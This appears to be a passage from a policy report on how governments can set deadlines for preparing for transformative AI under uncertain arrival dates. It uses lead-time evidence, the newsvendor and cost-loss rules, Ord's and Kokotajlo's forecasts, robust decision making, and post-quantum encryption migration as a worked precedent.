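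Early work is also worthwhile if it changes when people get help from advanced AI, who gets it or how good that help is. At present, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the US and UK can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If the rules for buying and approving AI still prevent this when superintelligence arrives, officials won't be able to use it on the problems they left for it to solve.

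How much can wait depends largely on whether institutions speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think many won't. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, technology would advance by 80 years' worth of change during the eight years it took to conclude a treaty. But they also expect AI to help states find, verify and enforce deals, which could make some treaties much quicker to conclude. The test also requires planners to predict the order in which AI's abilities will appear, and forecasters have a poor record on much easier questions. If helpful AI arrives later than expected, or proves untrustworthy, nobody will have done the work left to it.

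### Why lead times are hard to pin down

People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The AI Act originally allowed 24 months between its entry into force and the start of duties for standalone high-risk systems. The postponement extends that to 40 months, two-thirds longer. For AI in products, it extends the period from 36 months to 48. The standard remedy is to ignore the plan and look at how long similar tasks took, but the estimate depends on which tasks the planner counts as similar. Even among OSHA standards, it nearly doubles if the planner leaves out those with a time frame imposed from outside the agency.

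Crises shorten lead times, as happened with the Coronavirus Act, but planners can't schedule them. Relying on a crisis means accepting that harm will come before institutions are prepared, which is tolerable only if people can recover from it. Crises also speed up preparation most where institutions already have the capacity to respond, so the prospect of one is a poor reason to delay building that capacity.

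AI might shorten lead times too. Suppose a preparation takes T months and AI can do a share a of the work s times as fast. If the steps follow one another, the new lead time is

T × (1 − a + a/s)

If AI did 60% of the work on a 93-month standard ten times as fast, the lead time would fall to 43 months. If it did that 60% instantly, the standard would still take 37 months. The 60% is an invented figure. Judging from GAO's account of the process, AI could draft economic analyses and sort public comments, but hearings, site visits and lawsuits would take as long as they do now unless legislators changed the rules. Agencies would also have to learn to use AI well. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a synthesis of existing research, that this requires new routines, structures and data practices, which also take time to develop.

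The hardest work to estimate is work that nobody has thought of yet. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Less than two years after the Act entered into force, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because apps that do this had spread. The Montreal Protocol was better suited to such surprises. At first it required countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, but it let them tighten the limits as the science developed, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the gases out entirely. Countries could therefore set a date for the first version of the treaty without knowing what the final one would require.

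The third premise therefore holds best for a specific task that institutions have done before, and even then it gives a range. Replacing an economy's encryption is one of the better candidates, because engineers can list much of the work. Nobody can give a lead time for "preparing institutions" as a whole, because nobody has a complete list of the preparations. The durations below start and end at different kinds of events, so a short one may cover fewer stages.

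| Task and period | Observed duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK wage support, announcement to first claims | 1 month | Public record |
| UK AI institute, taskforce announced to institute launched | 6 months | Public record |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties, proposal to entry into force | 8 months | Council of the European Union; European Parliament and Council |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | Public record; European Parliament and Council |
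| US workplace standards, public start to final rule | 15 months to 19 years; average 7 years 9 months | GAO |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, UN resolution to entry into force | 8 years 3 months | Public record |
| Montreal Protocol, scientific warning to entry into force | 14 years 6 months | Public record |
| Functioning bureaucracy, 20 fastest reformers | 20 years on average | World Bank |

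## Calculating a deadline from uncertain dates

A planner who knows how long a preparation takes still has to decide how much risk of finishing late to accept. The fourth premise of the argument for a deadline is that planners know enough about the consequences of finishing late or early to make that decision. If they do, they can use a rule from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, to turn an arrival forecast into a deadline.

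### The newsvendor rule

The rule is named after a newsvendor who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The vendor loses money on each unsold paper and on each sale missed because the papers ran out. If a missed sale costs more than a leftover paper, the vendor should stock more than the typical day's demand. Planners face the same problem when they set a deadline without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

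Suppose each year of being ready too early costs e, perhaps because inspectors sit idle or rules hold back a harmless product. Each year of being ready too late costs l. Now consider postponing the deadline D by a day. If transformative AI has not arrived by D, the postponement saves a day's worth of e. If it has arrived, the postponement adds a day's worth of l. Writing F(D) for the chance that AI has arrived by D, postponing is worthwhile as long as

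e × (1 − F(D)) > l × F(D)

F(D) rises as D gets later, so eventually the two sides become equal, and postponing any further costs more than it saves. Rearranging gives the best deadline:

F(D) = e / (e + l)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early by the same amount, planners should be ready by the 10th percentile, the date by which there is a one in ten chance that transformative AI has arrived. If the two are equally bad, the deadline is the median. The latest date to start work is the deadline minus the time preparation takes. Mosca's inequality, a test for when to start replacing encryption, uses a similar subtraction.

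Factories have the same problem when they promise delivery dates. *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions* (2025) describes research that sets planned lead times by weighing early against late completion in this way.

The year a planner picks from a forecast is therefore a decision, and the best choice depends on how much harm different errors would do. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the best single number for several ways of weighing errors. The median is best if each additional year of error does the same harm, whether early or late, and the mean is best if the harm grows with the square of the error. The peak is best only if every miss is equally bad, however small. A government that plans for the mean is acting as if being ten years early were 100 times as bad as being one year early, and just as bad as being ten years late, which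 few officials would agree to if asked.

Minimising expected cost clearly makes sense for a factory that schedules thousands of jobs. *The Critical Ratio Rule*, an appendix to the textbook *Principles of Sequencing and Scheduling*, justifies it as the way to minimise the long-run cost of a recurring problem. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so a government can't make up for a disaster with savings on later arrivals. Expected cost can still be a reasonable guide to a single decision, and officials who particularly fear the worst outcomes can raise l to allow for that.

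### Two forecasts and their deadlines

Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought contains two forecasts detailed enough to test the rule. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

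| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Chance of arrival by the deadline | Deadline on Kokotajlo's forecast | Deadline on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much | 10% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 2027 or 2028 | 2031 |
| The same | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| One-ninth as much | 90% | After 2050 | About 2126 |

The two men's deadlines are eight years apart if being late is as bad as being early, but only two years apart if being late is nine times as bad. Both forecasts start at the present and differ mainly in how far they extend into the future, so they are closest at the early end. Officials who think being late is much worse than being early can therefore agree on a deadline without settling whose median is better.

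The rule also determines how large the safety margin should be. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the deadline falls three years before Kokotajlo's median and nine years before Ord's. A fixed three-year margin would be far too small for anyone who shares Ord's uncertainty. Even with the rule, officials may choose too small a margin. In newsvendor experiments, people tend to order too close to the average demand, and a planner with the same habit would set the deadline too close to the middle of the forecast.

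Some of the gap between the deadlines may arise because the forecasts define different events. AI could match top experts before it doubles the rate of progress, because laboratories and factories would need time to use it. If that delay were two years, Kokotajlo's forecast for Ord's event would have a 10th percentile of 2029, the same as Ord's, and a median of 2032. The remaining six years between the medians would be real disagreement. But nobody knows how long the delay would be, or whether AI might double the rate of progress while still worse than top experts at some tasks.

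In the discussion of Ord's Forethought essay, a reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord replied that if he used a more precise threshold, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, he would have to forecast how that date relates to the one he cares about. He would also have to work out how hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate, which hardly matters to his purpose. This is a good reason for planners to use his threshold, but the threshold makes his dates harder to compare with anyone else's.

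*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, still gives his median as 2038. But that year Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved several of its dates earlier, so the deadlines calculated from his forecast may now be too late.

### When the starting date has passed

Suppose a preparation takes five years. If finishing late is nine times as bad as finishing early, work should have started in 2022 by Kokotajlo's forecast and in 2024 by Ord's. If the two are equally bad, the starting dates are 2025 and 2033. Three of these four dates have passed.

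*Optimal Scheduling of Purchasing Orders for Large Projects* (Ronen and Trietsch, 1986) analyzes the reverse of the AI problem, in which a manager knows when a project will need a component but not how long delivery will take. Storing the component costs C for each period it arrives early, and delaying the project costs P for each period it arrives late. The manager should order early enough to have a P/(P + C) chance of receiving the component on time. If the calculated ordering date has already passed, the manager should order immediately and accept a higher expected cost than an earlier order would have brought.

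A ministry that begins a five-year preparation at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2031. Ord's forecast puts the chance that transformative AI arrives by then at roughly 20%, so starting now is about right if finishing late is four times as bad as finishing early. If finishing late is worse than that, the ministry should have started already. Whether the true ratio is nine or nine hundred, it should start now, so it doesn't need to work out which. For long preparations, the fourth premise therefore requires less knowledge than it seems to.

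The ratio matters more for short preparations. On Ord's forecast, a one-year preparation should start in 2028 if being late is nine times as bad as being early, in 2030 if it is four times as bad, and in 2037 if the two are equally bad. An official who treated all one-year preparations as equally urgent and started them in 2028 would do some of them nine years too soon.

Lead times are also uncertain. Planners can account for this by calculating the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished, across all combinations of arrival date and lead time. Under the invented forecast from the start of this report, a programme that starts today and takes five years has a 50% chance of being late. One that is equally likely to take two years or eight has a 36% chance, the average of 10% and 62%. The uncertain programme is less likely to be late because finishing three years sooner would cut the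 risk by 40 percentage points, while finishing three years later would add only 12.

Most preparations also depend on other preparations. The EU, for example, postponed duties that were already law under its AI Act because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow. Ronen and Trietsch also consider projects that need several components, where one late delivery holds up everything and the components that arrived on time sit in storage. The manager then has to work out the ordering dates together, because no single percentile gives the date for each component.

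The rule sets the timing of a task that someone has already decided to do, so it doesn't help a ministry decide what to drop when several preparations are late and there aren't enough people for all of them. To choose, the ministry has to compare what each task would achieve if it were ready in time, multiplied by the chance that it will be.

Suppose a team could set up either an incident-reporting scheme in two years or a new regulator in five, and neither would be useful if it came after transformative AI. On Ord's forecast, the scheme has more than a 90% chance of being ready in time and the regulator about 80%, so the regulator is the better choice if it is worth at least a quarter more than the scheme. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the scheme has about a 73% chance and the regulator between 37% and 50%, so the regulator would have to be worth up to twice as much. If officials think the regulator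 is five times as valuable, it is the better choice on both forecasts.

### One large loss

The newsvendor rule assumes that each additional year of lateness does about the same harm. This is plausible for a benefits agency that is slow to pay people who have lost their jobs to AI. It is much less plausible for an agreement between states to share power. Such an agreement could become impossible to reach once one of the states has superintelligence, so being a week late could be as bad as being a decade late.

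Call this one-off loss L. Postponing the deadline by a year still saves e if AI arrives later. But it costs L if AI arrives during that year, and it makes no difference if AI has already arrived, because the loss has already happened. What matters now is the hazard rate, the chance that AI arrives in the coming year given that it hasn't arrived yet. Postponing is worthwhile while

hazard rate < e / L

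Weather forecasters use the same reasoning in the cost-loss model. A farmer who can spend $1,000 to protect a $20,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on forecasting weather with AI, uses this model to judge how valuable forecasts are to different users, from those who will act on a small probability of a severe event to those who will act only when they can be confident of it.

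In the invented forecast, the hazard rate is 4% in the first year, about 6% in the second and 17% in the third. If being late is as bad as 100 years of being ready early, the threshold is 1% and planners should be ready immediately. If it is as bad as 15 years of being ready early, the threshold is 6.7%, so they should be ready by the end of the second year, before the hazard rate exceeds the threshold.

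If the loss equals only ten years of earliness costs, planners shouldn't prepare at all. Being ready by the end of the second year would incur about ten years of these costs on average and still leave a 10% chance of the loss. Planners who face a one-off loss therefore have to check whether preparing is worth its total cost before they look for the best date.

The hazard rate can also fall. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 35% chance that AI arrives during the next US presidential term and a 13% chance that it arrives during the term after that. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of the term in question, those chances rise to 49% and 35%. A government that was still unprepared in 2033 would therefore have somewhat less reason to hurry than it had in 2029. Under the newsvendor rule, by contrast, the case for being ready only gets stronger over time, as the cumulative chance that AI has arrived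 grows.

### Can the asymmetry justify anything?

Both rules depend on losses that nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that planners should assume an early arrival because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators might be in chaos. If governments started preparing in the 2020s and it arrived in 2050, they would have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, all of which would have been useful in the meantime.

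However, money and attention devoted to speculative scenarios are not available for present problems or beneficial uses of AI. Premature rules can also do harm. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, so the rules may protect them from competitors. Barriers to open-source development could concentrate power among a few companies. Restrictions might stop people from using today's AI for defence or from starting research projects, and nobody can count the projects that never began. Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Their report, which language models drafted under human direction, gives no figures for the costs of early or late preparation.

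This last objection arises because e/(e + l) approaches zero as l grows, which moves every deadline towards today, even for preparations that would hardly help. But l should include only the part of the catastrophe's harm that the preparation would prevent. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a licensing law would make it 0.01 percentage points less likely, having the law in time is worth $1 billion. If the law costs $2 billion, it isn't worth passing at any date. And if two proposals would prevent the same catastrophe, their advocates can't both count the full benefit.

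This limits the argument only if people can estimate how much a preparation would help, and for many AI policies such estimates are close to guesswork. If the catastrophe is human extinction, advocates can justify almost any cost by claiming even a small reduction in risk. But a government can reject unlimited spending and still conclude that it should spend much more than it does. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* points out that a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and that the effort to reduce the risk is nowhere near in proportion.

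Sarma and colleagues respond to the dispute by favouring actions that are useful in many futures. They recommend that governments build technical expertise, develop the ability to test AI systems, track capabilities and set up forums for international coordination. In the newsvendor rule, e is close to zero for these preparations because they are useful before transformative AI arrives, so they are due now whichever forecast one accepts. A detailed licensing law may have a much larger e. On Ord's forecast, it would be due in 2038 if being early were as bad as being late, so the two kinds of preparation shouldn't share a deadline.

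This is a good answer for cheap preparations, but the hardest disputes are about expensive ones. A treaty restricting AI chips would have large costs from the day it took effect, and most of its benefit would depend on dangerous AI being on the way. Looking for actions that work in every future would tend to exclude such a treaty, even if it were the only measure that worked in the worst future. For security policy, Sarma and colleagues themselves advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too soon.

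They also warn that the downsides of overreacting are easy to underestimate because they are diffuse and delayed, while catastrophic harms are vivid. After a disaster fails to happen, the bias can reverse. By January 2000, people could see how much the Y2K repairs had cost but not the failures they had prevented. Officials who expect to be judged that way in hindsight may do too little, whatever they privately think the risk is.

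The newsvendor rule leaves out a benefit of waiting because it keeps the forecast fixed. If officials will know much more in two years, waiting could keep them from writing a law for the wrong technology. Ord replies that uncertainty about the arrival date probably won't resolve until transformative AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. But officials might learn what a law should contain well before they learn when they will need it. That is a reason to postpone the details of the law, but not to postpone building a body that can write them.

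### Hedging and betting

Ord uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because society is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if AI will arrive early. If a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, spending 40% of its budget on that case would be a hedge, while spending all of it would be a bet and would leave nothing for the 80% chance that AI arrives later.

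He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. People who already work on making the arrival of AI go well hedge heavily, and he suspects, but isn't sure, that some of them have started betting.

Ord's example of a longer project is a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning it, selling it to a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and then allowing another year or more for people to act on it. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within those five years, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still a better choice than the best short project if it would otherwise have been more than 1.25 times as valuable.

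The calculation is simple and mostly convincing, but it assumes that the book has all its effect at the end of year five. An organisation that does a little good each year for decades would lose more than 20%, because AI could arrive before most of its work was done. The loss also depends on the forecast. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, and says that a project with ten or 100 times the impact could easily make up for this. Few projects have an advantage of that size. Ord guesses, more modestly, that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

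One reader of the Forethought essay replied that most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway. The reader argued that fewer people work on the problem now than will later, so each person's work counts for more. Plans are also easier to design for a world that still resembles today's, and if early arrival is more dangerous, there is more risk to reduce. The reader also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while long-term work is less useful if AI comes early. The reader saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, which would roughly halve the value of Ord's book.

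If short-term work transfers that well, betting on early arrival sacrifices little. Training people to test AI systems seems to transfer well. A campaign built around the politicians and companies that are powerful today is less likely to, since Ord expects many of them to have lost their positions by 2035. People who warn that AI will arrive by a certain year may also lose credibility if it doesn't.

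Another reader doubted that the specialists hedge as well as Ord believes. Many of them study problems other than alignment (making AI do what people intend) and assume there will be time to use the results. The reader had seen almost no research reports that considered how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

A government can prepare for a range of dates without asking every official to prepare for all of them. Ord suggests that people specialise. Someone who can achieve something this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come sooner. That person may feel foolish if AI arrives in year four, but this wouldn't show that the decision was wrong when they made it.

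### When nobody trusts the forecast

All of these calculations need a probability distribution, and the record of AI forecasting gives officials good reason to distrust any they are offered. They could instead choose the deadline with the lowest worst-case cost, which requires no probabilities. If a year of lateness costs nine times as much as a year of earliness, that deadline is one-tenth of the way from the earliest plausible arrival date to the latest. For a range from 2028 to 2060, it falls in early 2031. If the range extends to 2126, the far end of Ord's 80% interval, the deadline moves to late 2037. The possibility that AI arrives next century would be a strange reason to give a ministry almost seven more years to prepare.

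Robust decision making avoids relying on a single worst case. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed this approach at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, instead of starting with agreed probabilities and looking for the best plan, as conventional analysts do.

Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties. They then use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In each future, they measure the plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. This is different from the feeling of foolishness that Ord tells people to disregard. Next, they search the results for the combinations of conditions that cause high regret and change the plan to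 handle them. They repeat the process until the plan does tolerably well in most futures, or until the remaining weaknesses are clear enough for the decision-makers to choose.

For AI, the futures could combine arrival dates from 2027 to 2060 with different lead times, and with early rules that work well or badly. Waiting until 2030 would fail in most futures with an early arrival. Passing a detailed law now would fail in futures where the technology changes and the law is hard to amend. Analysts might then try a third plan, in which the legislature creates a regulator now and leaves the technical thresholds until later. This plan would probably fail in fewer futures than either of the first two.

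Someone still has to decide which futures to include, and leaving out an arrival in 2027 is much like giving it a probability of zero. The method also can't produce a good plan if none exists. If AI arrives in 2027, for example, every five-year preparation will be late. Because of this possibility, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start at once and put the quickest measures first.

Officials can return to probabilities at the end, once they know exactly which choice depends on them. Suppose the detailed law is 30 points better than the flexible plan if AI arrives before 2030, and 10 points worse if it arrives later. The detailed law is then the better choice if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 25%. Kokotajlo's forecast puts that chance at 28% or more, and Ord's puts it between 10% and 20%, so the detailed law would be better under Kokotajlo's forecast and the flexible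 plan would be better under Ord's.

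## A deadline calculated in practice: replacing encryption before quantum computers

Governments have already set deadlines to prepare for a technology whose arrival date nobody knows. They want to replace the encryption that protects most internet traffic before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI deadline. The year 2000 problem is a weaker precedent because its date was known in advance.

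Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key over an open network, which they then use to scramble their messages. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve these problems quickly if it were large and reliable enough. Its owner could read other people's messages and forge the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a message or wrote a software update.

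No one has disclosed having a quantum computer that can break current encryption. But an intelligence service can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once it has such a machine. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". If a spy copies a diplomatic cable this year, adopting better encryption in 2035 won't protect that copy from a machine built in 2036.

### Mosca's inequality

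Michele Mosca, who co-founded the security company evolutionQ, devised a simple test for when to start replacing encryption. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use it to argue for starting now. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration to new encryption takes, and Z is the number of years until the machine exists.

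Suppose X is 10, Y is 7 and Z is 12. The organisation finishes migrating in year 7. A message it sends just before then, with the old encryption, must stay secret until year 17. The machine arrives in year 12, so an eavesdropper who stored the message could read it five years too soon. Any message sent between year 2 and year 7 could also be read too soon. To prevent this, the organisation would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it would need to have started five years ago.

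This report calls Y the lead time. X, the unusual term, puts the deadline ten years before the arrival date.

Signatures don't have this problem, because a forger needs the machine when somebody checks the signature. So X is zero, and the same organisation has five years to spare. Moody and colleagues mention an exception for devices whose signature-checking code nobody can update after manufacture. If such a device may still be in use when the machine arrives, it needs the new signatures when it leaves the factory.

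### How soon the machine might arrive

The inequality treats Z as a single number, but nobody knows its value. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, within 24 hours. On average, the experts gave such a computer a 28% to 49% chance of existing within ten years and a 51% to 70% chance within 15. The averages are ranges because the experts chose probability ranges rather than exact numbers. The organisation in the example is exposed if the computer arrives within 17 years, so by these estimates its chance of exposure is at least as high as the 15-year figure.

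The individual estimates behind the averages varied widely, even though everyone answered the same very precise question. Seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%, according to a commentary by the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

The answers have also changed over time. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* put the upper ten-year figure at 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. It was 34% in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) and 49% a year later. Respondents had given higher chances for the mid-2030s in the 2019 to 2021 surveys than in the next two, so the recent rise followed a fall.

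Ivezic suspects that some of the latest jump is noise, because two or three people changing their answers can shift the average. But if one of the 26 respondents moves up to the middle band (30% to 70%), the upper figure rises by only about 1.5 points, so a 15-point jump would take about ten such moves. A change in who answered could also explain part of the jump, since there were 37 respondents in 2023 and none of the latest 26 were based in China.

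Researchers have meanwhile cut their estimates of how large the machine must be. In 2019 they thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney's estimate of May 2025 was under a million. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated about 100,000 for RSA, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day* (2026). That is a 200-fold fall in seven years, though the latest estimate depends on what Ivezic calls aggressive assumptions. Iceberg's machine would also take up to a week, so it might not pass the survey's 24-hour test, though a spy with a stored message could presumably wait that long.

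Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that elliptic-curve encryption, which is also widely used, will become vulnerable much earlier than RSA. In March 2026 Google's researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve encryption behind Bitcoin within minutes. Another study that month put the requirement as low as 10,000, according to ITPro's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (2026). Arqit sells protection against quantum computers, so it has little reason to play down the threat, but its *Two Clocks* advises caution about that result because it comes from a company that raised $300 million on its thesis and withheld key details.

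Nobody has built the machines these estimates describe. Google's Willow processor, which showed that errors can fall as engineers devote more qubits to correcting them, has 105 qubits. Google estimates that breaking Bitcoin's cryptography would take nearly 5,000 times as many.

### Where the dates came from

The first US date appears in the White House's *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022), a memorandum that sets the goal of "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". The public text doesn't forecast when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption, though there is also a classified annex. The memorandum calls for agencies to move as many systems as possible within a decade of the first standards for new encryption, which the White House expected by 2024. That decade would end by 2034, so the 2035 date seems to be based more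 on how fast agencies can work than on when the threat will arrive.

NIST published the standards in 2024, and its draft plan takes the 2035 date from the memorandum. Moody and colleagues say that new encryption has historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a standard to full use. At that pace, the migration would end between 2034 and 2044, so 2035 is close to the best case.

The draft's other date, 2030, began as a precaution against attacks by ordinary computers. NIST had planned to ban the weaker public-key methods, including RSA-2048, from January 2031. It now intends only to "deprecate" them at that point, meaning organisations may keep using them if they accept some risk. Organisations will be moving to quantum-resistant methods during those years anyway, so NIST presumably relaxed the deadline to spare them two migrations in quick succession.

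The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) is stricter. Agencies must change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030, and how those systems sign data by the end of 2031. The order cites the harvesting of encrypted data as a reason but again contains no forecast of when quantum computers able to break encryption will arrive.

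Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry this out. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) repeats the 2022 goal of reducing as much of the risk as feasible, but moves the deadline from 2035 to the end of 2030. Non-priority systems still have until 2035. The guidance says only that progress "may yield" the machine in the coming decade.

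Ivezic reports similar dates in the European Commission's and Canada's roadmaps. Google moved its target from the 2030s to 2029 after its March estimate, and IBTimes UK's *'Q-Day'* reports that the internet company Cloudflare is also aiming for about 2029.

| Who set the date | Date | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2022 | 2035 | As much of the federal migration as is feasible |
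| White House, 2026 | End of 2030 | Key agreement in the most important federal systems |
| White House, 2026 | End of 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| OMB, 2026 | 2035 | Remaining federal systems |
| European Commission | End of 2030 | Critical infrastructure |
| Canada | End of 2031 | High-priority systems in federal departments |
| Google and Cloudflare | 2029 | The companies' own migrations |

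The US plan orders its work by the logic of Mosca's inequality. OMB gives priority to systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, and the plan replaces key agreement, which harvesting threatens, before signatures. But its dates don't satisfy the inequality for long-lived secrets. If an agency sends a message with the old encryption at the end of 2030 and must keep it secret for ten years, the message is safe only if no quantum computer able to break that encryption exists before the end of 2040. The experts in the latest survey thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by about then. Counting back ten years from almost any of their forecasts gives a deadline that has passed or is very close. Officials therefore seem to have used the threat as a reason to hurry and then chosen a date they thought agencies could meet.

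### Why the dates moved

Most of the new estimates came from better algorithms and error correction, not larger machines. That makes Z hard to forecast by watching hardware, because a single paper can eliminate several years of engineering work. Google clearly responded to such a paper. It is less clear how much the estimates influenced the White House, which published no forecast in 2022 or 2026.

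AI may now be adding to the uncertainty. PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on cybersecurity, says in *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) that AI is helping researchers reduce the resources needed to break encryption. In December, Membrey wrote in *AI and encryption* (2026) that Anthropic had made the date feel a lot closer. If they are right, a forecast of Z depends partly on a forecast of AI progress and shares its problems.

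There is much less evidence that the work has sped up. In 2022, the White House asked for guidance to agencies within a year of the first standards. NIST published those standards in August 2024, so OMB's memo was about ten months late. Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026) reports that a draft had existed since at least July 2025. Companies may be even slower. ITPro cites a Juniper Research projection that only 27% of companies worldwide will deploy the new encryption by 2035.

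The US government set an earlier deadline mainly by requiring less by that date. In 2022 it had one goal for all civilian systems, and in 2026 it picked out the ones where delay would do the most harm. This is a sensible response to a shorter window, and it doesn't depend on completing a ten-year migration in four and a half years.

### What carries over to AI

Experts disagree about when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 in a day almost as much as AI forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, even though only the first event has an agreed definition. That definition may also turn out to describe the wrong target, if elliptic-curve encryption is broken first. A government that builds such a computer might keep it secret, as an AI company might with a dangerous capability. The case for the encryption deadline therefore doesn't rest on better forecasts.

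It matters more that the replacement exists. NIST spent ten years inviting cryptographers to attack the candidates before it chose its standards. Until then, the White House forbade civilian agencies to buy commercial quantum-resistant products for their operations but encouraged them to run tests. Waiting was reasonable then, because agencies might have bought encryption that didn't match the eventual standards. Most of that reason disappeared once the standards were out.

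The new encryption could still have flaws, since nobody has proved that it will resist every future attack. Membrey advises organisations to switch now but not to rely on the new encryption alone. They can combine old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both, although Moody and colleagues warn that this adds complexity and usually means a second migration later. Agencies must also build systems that let them change the encryption without replacing everything else.

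A few preparations for transformative AI are at this stage. A hospital can buy backup power today, but nobody has a tested method for controlling AI much more capable than people, so a deadline for installing one would also be a deadline for inventing it. Such research is hard to schedule, as Armstrong and Sotala pointed out about AI itself. A government can set a date for funding the research or reviewing the results, but it can't work out when to start by counting back from the arrival date, because nobody knows how long the research will take.

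Encryption planners can also list most of their work. OMB names the vulnerable algorithms, and agencies can search their systems for them, partly with automated tools. Even this search has been slow. The White House ordered yearly inventories in 2022, and OMB's plan still has agencies working on inventories in 2027. For AI, officials could write a similar list for a narrow task, such as finding every benefits office that would need more staff after mass layoffs, but nobody could write one for a goal as broad as "preparing institutions".

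A complete list doesn't help much if no one has the authority to order the work. An agency head can tell staff to replace a server, but Bitcoin has no one in charge, and its users have to agree on any change to its signatures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, concludes that the main constraint is governance, not technology. It argues that a timely migration would be finished before even an optimistic date of 2035 for a code-breaking quantum computer. That leaves less margin than the study suggests, because the surveyed experts put the chance of such a machine within ten years at up to 49%. An AI treaty is more like Bitcoin than like a federal agency, because each state has to consent.

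The strongest argument for starting to replace encryption now is that delay does harm even before a quantum computer can break it, because spies can store each year's messages and decrypt them later. A later arrival date would reduce that harm but not eliminate it. Starting early also costs fairly little, since agencies can include much of the work in upgrades they had already planned. By the cost rule for setting deadlines, both facts favour an early date, and Ivezic is right that it makes little practical difference whether the ten-year chance is 28% or 49%.

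Some AI risks have a similar structure. If someone steals a model or publishes its weights, nobody can recall the copies when people later find more dangerous ways to use them. Protecting the weights therefore can't wait until those uses appear. An agreement between states to share power also has to come before any of them expects to win.

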